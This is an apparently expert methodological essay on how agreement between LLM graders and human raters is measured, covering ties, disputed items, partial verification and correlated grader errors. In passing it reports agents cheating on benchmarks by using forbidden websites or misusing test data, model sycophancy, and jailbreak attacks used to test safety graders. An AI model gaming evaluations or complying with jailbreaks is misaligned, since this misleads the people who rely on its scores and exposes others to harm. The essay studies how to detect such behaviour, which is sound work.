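Ties come mostly from close comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. The more clearly one model beat the other, the fewer ties there were (a correlation of −0.575), and among the most evenly matched pairs the median tie rate was 21%. The paper leaves ties out of its main analysis but describes the resulting estimates as optimistic.

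### MT-Bench with and without ties

The well-known result that GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time leaves out ties. Zheng and colleagues also reported the figures with ties kept. These are for the first question in each MT-Bench conversation:

| | Ties kept | Ties dropped | Share of votes dropped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 36% |
| Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 34% |
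| Chance | 33% | 50% | |

Dropping ties removed 484 of the votes that compared GPT-4 with a person. In each of these, at least one of the two had called a tie, and by subtraction, they agreed on only about 32% of them. Two people agreed on about 27% of the votes dropped from their comparison.

Some of the rise from 66% to 85% comes from the higher chance level, since a random guess is right more often with two options than with three. But if we correct each figure for its own chance level, agreement between GPT-4 and people still rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

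Dropping ties raised both GPT-4's figure and the human figure, so the gap between them changed less. GPT-4 led by three points with ties and by four without them. On the second question in each conversation, it trailed by one point with ties (66% against 67%) but led by three without them.

GPT-4 could also create ties by being inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, they counted the verdict as a tie. Dropping ties therefore removed many of the pairs on which the grader had visibly failed. Their results for Chatbot Arena show how much this can help a weak grader:

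| Grader, compared with people | Ties kept | Ties dropped | Share of votes dropped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude (2023) | 53% | 84% | 52% |

GPT-4 led Claude and GPT-3.5 by 10 or 11 points when ties were kept, but by only 3 or 4 points when they were left out. Claude, which had lost more than half of its votes, also moved ahead of GPT-3.5 when ties were left out.

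Other graders hardly ever call a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) covers about 5,100 comparisons that people made between answers from search-based chatbots. People called 32% of them ties, counting votes that both answers were bad, while GPT-4.1 called only 4% ties. When people and GPT-4.1 both chose a winner, they agreed on 2,298 of 3,400 comparisons, or 68%. Over all the comparisons, agreement can't have been above about 49%, because GPT-4.1 chose a winner in most of those that people had called ties.

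Agreement "without ties" can also be calculated in two ways. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested a second method, which scores each answer by how many relevant facts it contains and treats close scores as a tie. If we drop every comparison that either people or the grader called a tie, this method agrees with people slightly more often than GPT-4.1, 70% against 68%. If we drop only the ties that people called and count the grader's own ties as misses, the method's agreement falls to 54% and GPT-4.1's to 66%.

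### An audit of 21 graders in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They report kappa and exact match, which is raw agreement on items that people did not call ties. On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every grader. They call this gap "kappa deflation", attribute it to chance agreement, and recommend treating kappa as the main result.

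Chance agreement seems to explain less than half of the gap between exact match and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best grader on MT-Bench by kappa, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Without ties there are two possible labels. If they are equally common, chance agreement is 0.50, and an exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, as it would be for three equally common labels, but that would raise kappa to 0.77. For the two published figures to describe the same items, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. With two labels, that would require one label to be the correct answer for about 81% of items, but the paper describes the labels as balanced.

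The figures make more sense if kappa includes the ties that exact match leaves out. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.511 implies a raw agreement of

0.511 × (1 − 0.333) + 0.333 = 0.67

This is very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties kept. Dropping ties would then account for about 18 points of the 34-point gap, and correcting for chance would account for the other 16. This is an inference, because the paper does not specify which items its kappa covers.

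One way to check this is with RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks. Each item has a response that people chose and one they rejected, so there are no ties, and the researchers randomised their order. Kappa should therefore be close to 2 × exact match − 1. The table compares that prediction with the reported kappa for four of the graders.

| Grader | MT-Bench: predicted | MT-Bench: reported | RewardBench: predicted | RewardBench: reported |
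|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Across all 21 graders, the reported kappa is within about 0.04 of the formula's prediction on RewardBench, which has no ties, but 0.19 to 0.25 below it on MT-Bench, which has many.

Norman and colleagues are still right that 85% makes these graders look better than they are. But a reader who thinks chance agreement is the only problem might report a kappa of 0.70, calculated without ties, and believe that this solves it.

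The MT-Bench kappas also fall in a narrow range, from 0.38 to 0.51. Agreement between two people in the 2023 data, corrected for chance in the same way, is about 0.45 for the first question and 0.5 for the second. On JudgeBench, the third benchmark, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the same graders range from 0.27 to 0.88. The graders clearly differ in ability, but labels that people dispute can't show much of that difference.

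### Why people disagree about an item

Ties are different from disputed items. An item is disputed when people give it different labels. If everyone agrees that two answers are equally good, "tie" is the right label and the item is not disputed.

Suppose raters must decide whether a model encouraged a user's delusion. In one transcript, the user says that the neighbours are watching the house, and nothing shows whether this is true. More context might settle the matter. In another, the user's belief is plainly false and the model replies, "That sounds frightening." Some raters will count sympathy as encouragement and others won't, because the rubric can reasonably be read either way. In a third, the model endorses the delusion in its last message, but one rater mislabels the transcript after stopping before the end. A second reading would correct this mistake.

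A split vote looks the same in all three cases, but Zheng and colleagues collected some evidence about causes. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the person GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of these disagreements and were willing to change their own choice in 34%, so many of the disagreements were not plain errors by the grader. But settling disputes this way also raises agreement, because raters see the grader's answer before giving their final one.

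### When more than one label is defensible

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a single rater could consider more than one label correct. They call this rating indeterminacy, attribute it to missing context or an incomplete definition, and distinguish it from rater error. Most audits use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one label. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

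Forcing raters to choose one label loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. If all of that 60% think "not toxic" is the only reasonable label, 40% of raters accept "toxic". If half of that 60% think either label is reasonable, 70% of raters accept "toxic". A moderator who removes comments when most raters accept "toxic" should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, although the votes are identical.

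Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters when choosing a grader. They had eight commercial language models rate items in both formats across 11 tasks, such as judging toxicity or factual consistency. The human labels were forced-choice only, so the researchers simulated the response sets. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had estimated for the models. Then they picked the best grader by each measure of agreement and checked how well it filtered content and estimated prevalence.

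The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model would also accept the label it had not chosen ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions matched people's 30% less well than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. The 30% figure depends on simulated human answers, so it shows how large the problem could be rather than its usual size. A measure based on response sets, which include every label a grader would accept, chose better graders. It did almost as well when the researchers had both forced-choice and response-set labels for only 100 items and estimated the rest.

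Dropping items with split votes would not solve this problem, because five raters may all choose "not toxic" while each thinks "toxic" is also defensible. The item would then stay in the sample as a clear case. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with instructions on when to use it. This helps only if the auditor keeps the items that get this label.

### Human disagreement as a reference level

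Because people disagree too, many papers compare a grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this comparison can hide a grader's errors. In one of its datasets, MNLI, each of about 10,000 sentence pairs has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares the majority human label with the label that Claude 3 Sonnet gave most often in 20 attempts. "Alpha" in the table means Krippendorff's alpha.

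| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha, grader and majority | Raw agreement, grader and majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the grader looks as good as a person or slightly better, but it was wrong on 11% of the items where all five people agreed. Those items accounted for about a third of its disagreements with the majority. Keeping only unanimous items would raise its raw agreement from 82% to 89%, but it would then look worse than a person, because the people would agree on every item.

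A grader can exceed human agreement on disputed items without any skill. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a coin toss will always match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a random labeller and found that it could appear to match human agreement when enough items were disputed. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a grader can replace a human annotator, has a similar weakness. A random grader never passed when the human agreement coefficient was above 0.1, but started to pass below that. The paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

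Dropping disputed items doesn't always make a grader look better. Elangovan and colleagues also examined summaries that three experts had scored from 1 to 5 for coherence. Restricting the set to the 12% with unanimous scores raised the Spearman correlation between Mistral Large and the experts from 0.56 to 0.62 but lowered alpha from 0.49 to 0.35. The experts agreed most often at the ends of the scale. Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 for about 24% of summaries. Spearman correlation can stay high when a grader avoids the extremes, as long as it puts the summaries in the right order, but alpha falls because the scores themselves differ from the experts'.

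Researchers also sometimes compare a grader's agreement with the human majority to the agreement between individual people. A majority is less noisy than one person, so it is easier to match. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a grader agreed with the majority on which of two arguments was more persuasive 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 56% of the time. The paper calls the grader's figure substantially above the human baseline. But if each person independently picks the more popular argument 67% of the time, two people will agree only 56% of the time. In the paper's data, an average of 65% of raters sided with the majority, which leaves the grader about 7 points ahead instead of 16. Even this comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority.

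Human agreement should be measured on the same items as the grader's agreement. *MindTailor* (2026), a system for emotional support, compared its graders with one another and found agreement of 66% to 76% with ties and 82% to 91% without. It used the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench as a human reference, but those figures come from different people judging different answers to different questions, so they don't measure how often people would have disagreed about emotional support.

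A grader can also have a specific fault even when it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a grader to sort models' responses to users who disagreed with them. When classifying what happened to the model's original claim, the grader had a kappa of 0.52 with a human expert, and two people had a kappa of 0.54 with each other. The paper took this as a sign that the four categories were hard for anyone to tell apart. Yet when both people agreed on the category, the grader matched them only 45% of the time. This figure was 85% after the researchers merged the four categories into two, based on whether the model kept or dropped its claim. The grader could apply this simpler distinction, but disagreement between people doesn't explain its trouble with the original four categories.

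### Whether to drop them

The best reason for dropping disputed items is that some of them have no correct answer. Counting a disagreement there as the grader's error penalises it for failing to guess which reading of the rubric the raters had in mind. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this view. It classified a text as ambiguous when two people disagreed about it, then compared language models with a third person. Disagreements between the models and the third person were concentrated in the ambiguous texts, where the models also disagreed more with each other. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the instructions rather than from faults in particular models.

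Unanimous items are also a good place to start debugging a grader. If five people agree and the grader doesn't, the grader is probably wrong, and the auditor can look for the reason.

The grader still scores disputed items when someone runs the evaluation. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 transcripts are clear, 270 of these show the behaviour, and the grader labels all 9,000 correctly. People disagree about the other 1,000, and on average 40% of raters would say these show the behaviour. The grader flags 600 of them. The evaluation then reports a rate of 8.7%, while a typical person labelling everything would report 6.7%. A more lenient grader that also labelled the clear transcripts correctly but flagged only 200 of the disputed ones would report 4.7%. An audit that left out disputed items would find 100% agreement for both graders.

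For this comparison, the auditor doesn't need a correct answer for any of the 1,000 transcripts, only the share of people who would flag each one. This is why some researchers treat the whole spread of human labels as the target. However, the labels have to come from people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the combined votes of 32 language models matched the spread of human labels about as well as two to four human labels per item would. They estimate that adding more models would improve the match very little.

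A tie can also be an important finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied whether the data used to train chatbots rewards sycophancy. Three graders judged whether the preferred or the rejected response was more agreeable in about 14,200 pairs, and each called 40% to 46% of the pairs ties. The graders' kappas with each other were only 0.29 to 0.41, largely because they disagreed about which pairs were ties. Dropping the ties would make the graders look more consistent, but it would also remove evidence against the idea that the data rewards sycophancy, because in those pairs the preferred response was no more agreeable than the rejected one.

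Leaving items out of a reliability test is reasonable when the evaluation leaves out the same ones. A program can find every item where the grader's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, send those items to people, and report the grader's agreement on the rest along with the number sent. Disagreement between human raters can't be used to filter items this way, because most items in an evaluation have no human labels.

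## Auditing only what the grader flagged

When a grader flags a few hundred outputs out of many thousands, people usually want to read the flagged ones first. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two tests of AI agents that use flags to catch cheating. In PaperBench, a grader searches the agents' logs for forbidden websites and marks those runs for review and disqualification. In PostTrainBench, a grader raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents. Reviewing the flags can clear an agent that was falsely accused, but it can't uncover cheating the grader missed.

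The term partial verification comes from medicine, where doctors usually biopsy only the patients whose scans look abnormal, so nobody learns how many cancers the scans missed. Auditing only flagged items often makes a grader look worse than it is, whereas the samples in the previous two sections mostly made graders look better.

### Precision without sensitivity

Suppose a grader flags 670 of 10,000 outputs, and people label all 670 and find that 180 are harmful.

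| | Human: harmful | Human: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Unflagged | ? | ? | 9,330 |

The grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 180 of 670, or 27%. To calculate its sensitivity, the auditor would also need the number of harmful outputs among the 9,330 that nobody read. Using only the labelled items would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, whatever the grader's quality, because it flagged every item in the sample. Raw agreement in this sample equals the precision, but if the grader missed no harmful outputs, it graded about 95% of the 10,000 outputs correctly.

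Many medical studies include a few patients with negative tests, and pooling them with the rest gives misleading error rates. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, sensitivity is 50 of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 of 60, or 58%.

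Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients with abnormal scans to all 100 patients with abnormal scans, which gives about 67 cancers. The same calculation for normal scans gives 50. Sensitivity is then 67 of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 91%. The correction reverses the earlier impression that the scan was good at detecting cancer but poor at identifying patients without it.

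The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, verification is effectively random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that precision needs no correction if only the test result determines who is verified, but can be biased if doctors also use other information. For the same reason, an auditor who reads only the most alarming flags will probably overestimate precision.

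Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. Some fields handle it better. *Screening for Depression in the General Population*, a review of a depression questionnaire, included 14 studies with partial verification, but 8 of them had interviewed everyone above a cut-off score plus a random share of the rest, and corrected for the unequal sampling.

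### The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of safety graders, examined only flagged outputs. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and used five attack methods to try to make four open-weight models comply. A grader called StrongREJECT scored each output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers explain that most attempts fail, so labelling the rest would have spent their budget on outputs that nearly everyone would call safe.

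People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the paper counts 3 or more as harmful. That made 1,437 outputs (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, though the paper's text swaps the two percentages. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of those on whether the output was harmful.

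They then compared four other graders with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 outputs. The subset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack. Many accuracies were close to 50%. One grader, the HarmBench classifier, correctly labeled 45% of one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of another's.

Changing the decision threshold wouldn't have solved this. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a grader's scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The area for the grader JailJudge on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

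### What these labels support

The labels are good evidence that StrongREJECT raises many false alarms under attack. If the labelled outputs are typical of those it flags, about four-fifths of its flags are wrong. It then overstates the share of outputs that are harmful, unless it misses at least as many harmful outputs as it wrongly flags. The two kinds of error cancel out exactly when sensitivity equals precision, so its sensitivity would have to be 22% or less.

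Safety tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the grader flags at least one output. An attack that produces more outputs per request therefore gives the grader more chances to flag one wrongly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

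That correction can go too far when a request has several flagged outputs. At a precision of 22%, if errors were independent, the chance that at least one flagged output is harmful would be 70% for five outputs and 91% for ten. The true chance is probably lower, because a grader that misgrades one answer to a request may well misgrade similar ones. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

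The definition of harm affects precision too. The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A grader that looks for usable instructions would contradict some of these labels even when it applied its own definition correctly. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests graders that look for factual errors in answers based on source documents, found a similar mismatch when people reviewed 25 flags that an automatic label had counted as false positives. None was a false alarm, and in 22 the grader had found a real error that the label didn't cover.

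The paper's broadest claim, that graders do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations, goes beyond its sample. Suppose nine-tenths of harmless outputs are plain refusals, which a grader always scores below any harmful output, and the other tenth are the kind that StrongREJECT flags. If the area under the curve is 0.55 for that tenth, it is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.955

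for all harmless outputs, assuming that the unflagged harmful ones are no harder to recognise. The same grader could therefore produce the near-chance results in this paper and the high agreement in earlier studies. An area of 0.955 would still be little comfort to someone measuring attack success, because the false alarms come from the difficult tenth.

The filter also makes two of the paper's other findings harder to interpret. The researchers found no consistent relation between grader scores and human ratings on the full 1-to-5 scale, but the filter kept only high-scoring outputs, and this range restriction lowers correlations. They also found that outputs didn't become more harmful as the attacks progressed, but they note that the filter probably removed many refusals, which would make harmfulness look high from the start.

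### Shared errors

StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, even if it were 99% accurate over all outputs, flagged and unflagged. It flagged all 2,746 outputs, so it was right about every harmful one and wrong about every harmless one. Graders that resemble StrongREJECT will also tend towards 50%.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose two graders have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, and their errors have a correlation of ρ among harmful items and also among harmless ones. Among the items that the first grader flagged, the second flags these shares:

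harmful items: sensitivity + ρ × (1 − sensitivity)

harmless items: false positive rate + ρ × (1 − false positive rate)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the second grader's J on the flagged items:

J on flagged items = (1 − ρ) × J on all items

The table applies this to graders with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Correlation of errors | Sensitivity on flagged items | Specificity on flagged items | Accuracy, balanced flagged sample |
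|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |

If two graders' errors are unrelated, auditing only the items one grader flagged doesn't distort the other's measured sensitivity or specificity. Shared errors sharply lower the second grader's measured specificity and slightly raise its measured sensitivity, so it appears to flag almost everything.

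Two graders' errors can be strongly correlated only because some items are much harder than others. Suppose 90% of harmless outputs are refusals that neither grader ever flags, and each grader independently flags 70% of the other 10%. The correlation between their errors on harmless outputs is then 0.68. Auditing only the outputs that one grader flagged excludes all the refusals, so the other grader's measured specificity falls from 93% to 30%.

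An accuracy of 55% on a balanced flagged sample corresponds to a J of 0.10. That result could come from poor graders with unrelated errors or from good graders whose errors are nearly the same as the filter's, and the flagged items alone aren't enough to tell which.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has some evidence that its graders fail on the same outputs. The researchers tested each grader on the outputs that all the others had labelled wrongly. Three of the graders were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these outputs. The same drop could occur if the graders tended to flag nearly everything, because the outputs that the others got wrong would then be almost all harmless.

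In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a harsher kind of filtering on language-understanding benchmarks. They removed the items that were easy for one model, then tested 18 models on the rest. On MNLI, where a random guess is right a third of the time, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with a strong model, none scored above 45%. Models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. The remaining items also included a disproportionate number that people disagreed on.

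The four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3, all open models from 2024 or earlier. Their accuracies can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models, but newer graders share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found substantially correlated errors among both open and frontier graders. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21 in their main set of ten, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of grader, and the correlation persisted in each vendor's more capable versions.

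*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate or came from the same developer. If this is also true of graders, an audit based on one strong grader's flags could underrate another strong grader more than a weak one.

### Keeping the behaviours that are easy to judge

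*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a smaller benchmark, ReliableBench, to make safety tests more dependable. The researchers ranked the 100 requests, which they call behaviours, by how accurately the four graders had judged the outputs, and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% (in the text) or 53% (in a figure caption).

This is extreme-case sampling again, now applied to the evaluation itself. The graders haven't improved, and the 70% applies only to the 41 behaviours that remain. A researcher can reasonably use that figure when comparing attacks on those behaviours, but it doesn't show how reliable a grader would be on all 100. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If a benchmark dropped propaganda for that reason, a model could become more willing to write it without its score changing.

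Part of the increase is also probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose which behaviours to keep and to measure the graders' accuracy on them. Suppose every behaviour were equally hard and a single grader had a true accuracy of 57% on each. With about 27 outputs per behaviour, the average in the balanced subset, the grader's accuracy on its best 41 behaviours would still appear to be about 66%. Averaging over four graders would shrink this effect. The researchers found a similar decline in accuracy across models and attacks as they added harder behaviours, but a fair test of the 70% figure would need newly labelled outputs.

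The paper's other benchmark, JudgeStressTest, is at the opposite extreme. It contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four graders labelled correctly, so the graders' average accuracy on it can't exceed 25%. It could help developers find a grader's weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how accurate the grader would be in ordinary use.

### How many harmful items could be missing

In the example with 10,000 outputs, suppose the auditor now takes a random sample of 300 of the 9,330 unflagged outputs and finds that none is harmful. The grader may still have missed some harmful outputs. If a share q of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is about (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 300 and q = 1%, this chance is about 5%. In general, when a random sample of n contains no harmful outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on q is about 3/n, which is known as the rule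 of three.

One percent of 9,330 is about 93, so the grader could have missed as many as 93 outputs. It caught 180, so its sensitivity could be as low as 180 of 273, or 66%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| Random unflagged outputs read, none harmful | Upper limit on share missed | Upper limit on number missed | Lower limit on sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 6% | 560 | 24% |
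| 100 | 3% | 280 | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 93 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 95% |

The sample of 300 establishes the prevalence fairly well. Between 180 and 273 outputs are harmful, or 1.8% to 2.7%, while the grader flagged 6.7%. Specificity is about 95% at both ends of that range. Only sensitivity remains very uncertain, because even if the grader missed harmful outputs in only a tiny share of the unflagged set, they can be numerous compared with the harmful outputs it caught.

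A single miss would change the estimate a lot. Each harmful output among the 300 represents about 31 in the full set, so the estimated sensitivity is 100% with no misses, 85% with one and 74% with two. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their cancer example, where corrected sensitivity rose from 57% to 100% as the number of cancers found after normal scans fell from five to zero. They also cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

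Finding no misses is more informative when the behaviour is common. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person labelled 300 randomly drawn model outputs, 50 for each of six diagnoses. The grader had marked 51 as revealing a diagnosis. Nineteen of those were wrong, and the person found no missed cases among the other 249. By the rule of three, up to about 1.2% of those 249 could be misses. That is 3 outputs, compared with 32 correct flags, so sensitivity in such a sample is probably at least 91%. The researchers then reviewed positive verdicts that rested only on symptoms, the source of most of the false alarms, and changed 890 of 1,084 labels for model outputs to negative. Focusing on flagged items made sense at that point because the random sample had shown errors only among them.

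Lawyers sample the unflagged side with an elusion test. When software sorts a company's files for a lawsuit, the test takes a random sample of the documents that the company doesn't plan to hand over or have people review. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* describes the test as increasingly popular when relevant documents are rare. In a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, reported by FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 from 590,706 such documents contained two relevant ones. That implies about 490 relevant documents among all 590,706, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800.

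If a grader flags nothing, an audit of only the flagged cases has nothing to label. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example from an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. No correction for error rates could have recovered the defect rate from a reported rate of zero. The fault was mostly in how the developers had connected the system. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the final check didn't use the grader's quality scores or notes.

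Some auditors use several graders and read whatever any of them flags. A second grader helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If each misses 30% of harmful items, 9% get past both when their errors are independent, but almost 20% do when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests whether AI agents follow banking rules, also checked unflagged runs. Its author labelled 50 runs that at least one of two graders had flagged and 50 that neither had, without seeing the graders' labels.

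An auditor might instead use a stronger model to check the unflagged items while people check the flagged ones. Medical researchers call it differential verification when the type of check depends on the test result. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who failed the test got an X-ray and most of those who passed got a follow-up phone call. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. When de Groot and colleagues used only the X-rays and corrected for the missing ones, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the study's 97% target. A second model could similarly miss harmful outputs that a person would notice, particularly if it shares the first grader's errors.

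## What published alignment audits sample

Each audit described below mixed clear and doubtful items instead of sampling only the two ends of the scale, and its agreement figure depends on the proportion of each. *Bloom* deserves the closest look because it openly argues that agreement at the ends of the scale matters most.

### The forty transcripts in Bloom

Gupta and colleagues write in an appendix that they chose the 40 transcripts "from across the behavior presence score spectrum", so they didn't select only extreme cases. They labelled the transcripts by hand after settling the grader's instructions, then had 11 language models score them. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom gives the models' rank correlations with the human scores to three decimal places. The table shows six of these correlations with approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated using Fisher's transformation with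 a standard error of √(1.06/37).

| Grader | Rank correlation with people | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.52 |

The intervals for the two best graders overlap between 0.74 and 0.86. This overlap doesn't show that they are equally good, because both scored the same 40 transcripts and their scores had a correlation of 0.85. An approximate test that allows for this favours Opus 4.1, with a p-value of about 0.02. But Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 graders, so some of its lead may be luck. Gupta and colleagues add that they refined the grading instructions by looking at where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 failed, which probably helped both.

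A sample from the whole scale probably has a wider spread of scores than many of the evaluations Bloom runs. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a rate of 0% for delusional sycophancy, so almost none of its transcripts can have scored 7 or more. If an evaluation's scores had half the spread of the audit's, the formula for range restriction would lower a correlation of 0.86 to about 0.64.

### Whether the ends of the scale matter most

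Gupta and colleagues' argument for trusting the grader has four steps:

1. Bloom usually reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.
2. It therefore matters less whether the grader matches people over the whole scale than whether it is well calibrated at the extremes.
3. Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently on low and high scores.
4. So the grader is fit for this use.

When a threshold decides which transcripts count as showing the behaviour, scores near the threshold matter more than scores at the extremes. If the grader gives a transcript 10 and a person gives it 7, the three-point gap doesn't change whether it counts, but a one-point gap between the grader's 7 and the person's 6 does.

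Suppose the human score differs from the grader's by a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, whatever score the grader gives.

| Grader's score | Chance that the human score falls on the other side of the threshold |
|---:|---:|
| 1 or 2 | 0.1% or less |
| 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 7 | 37% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 9 | 5% |
| 10 | 1% |

If its scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the grader would misclassify about 12% of transcripts. Nine-tenths of these errors would come from transcripts it scored 5 to 8.

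The better agreement on low and high scores could also come partly from how the scores were grouped. Gupta and colleagues sorted them into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). An error can push a score out of the medium group in two directions, but out of the low or high group in only one. The grader in the table is equally noisy at every score, yet people would agree with 81% of its low scores, 62% of its medium scores and 85% of its high scores.

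The result is more useful than the word "extremes" suggests, because the high group starts exactly at the threshold and agreement in that group is therefore the grader's precision. But the sample is small. If the 40 transcripts were spread evenly over the ten scores, 16 would be in the high group. Even if people agreed with all 16, up to 17% of the grader's flags overall could be wrong.

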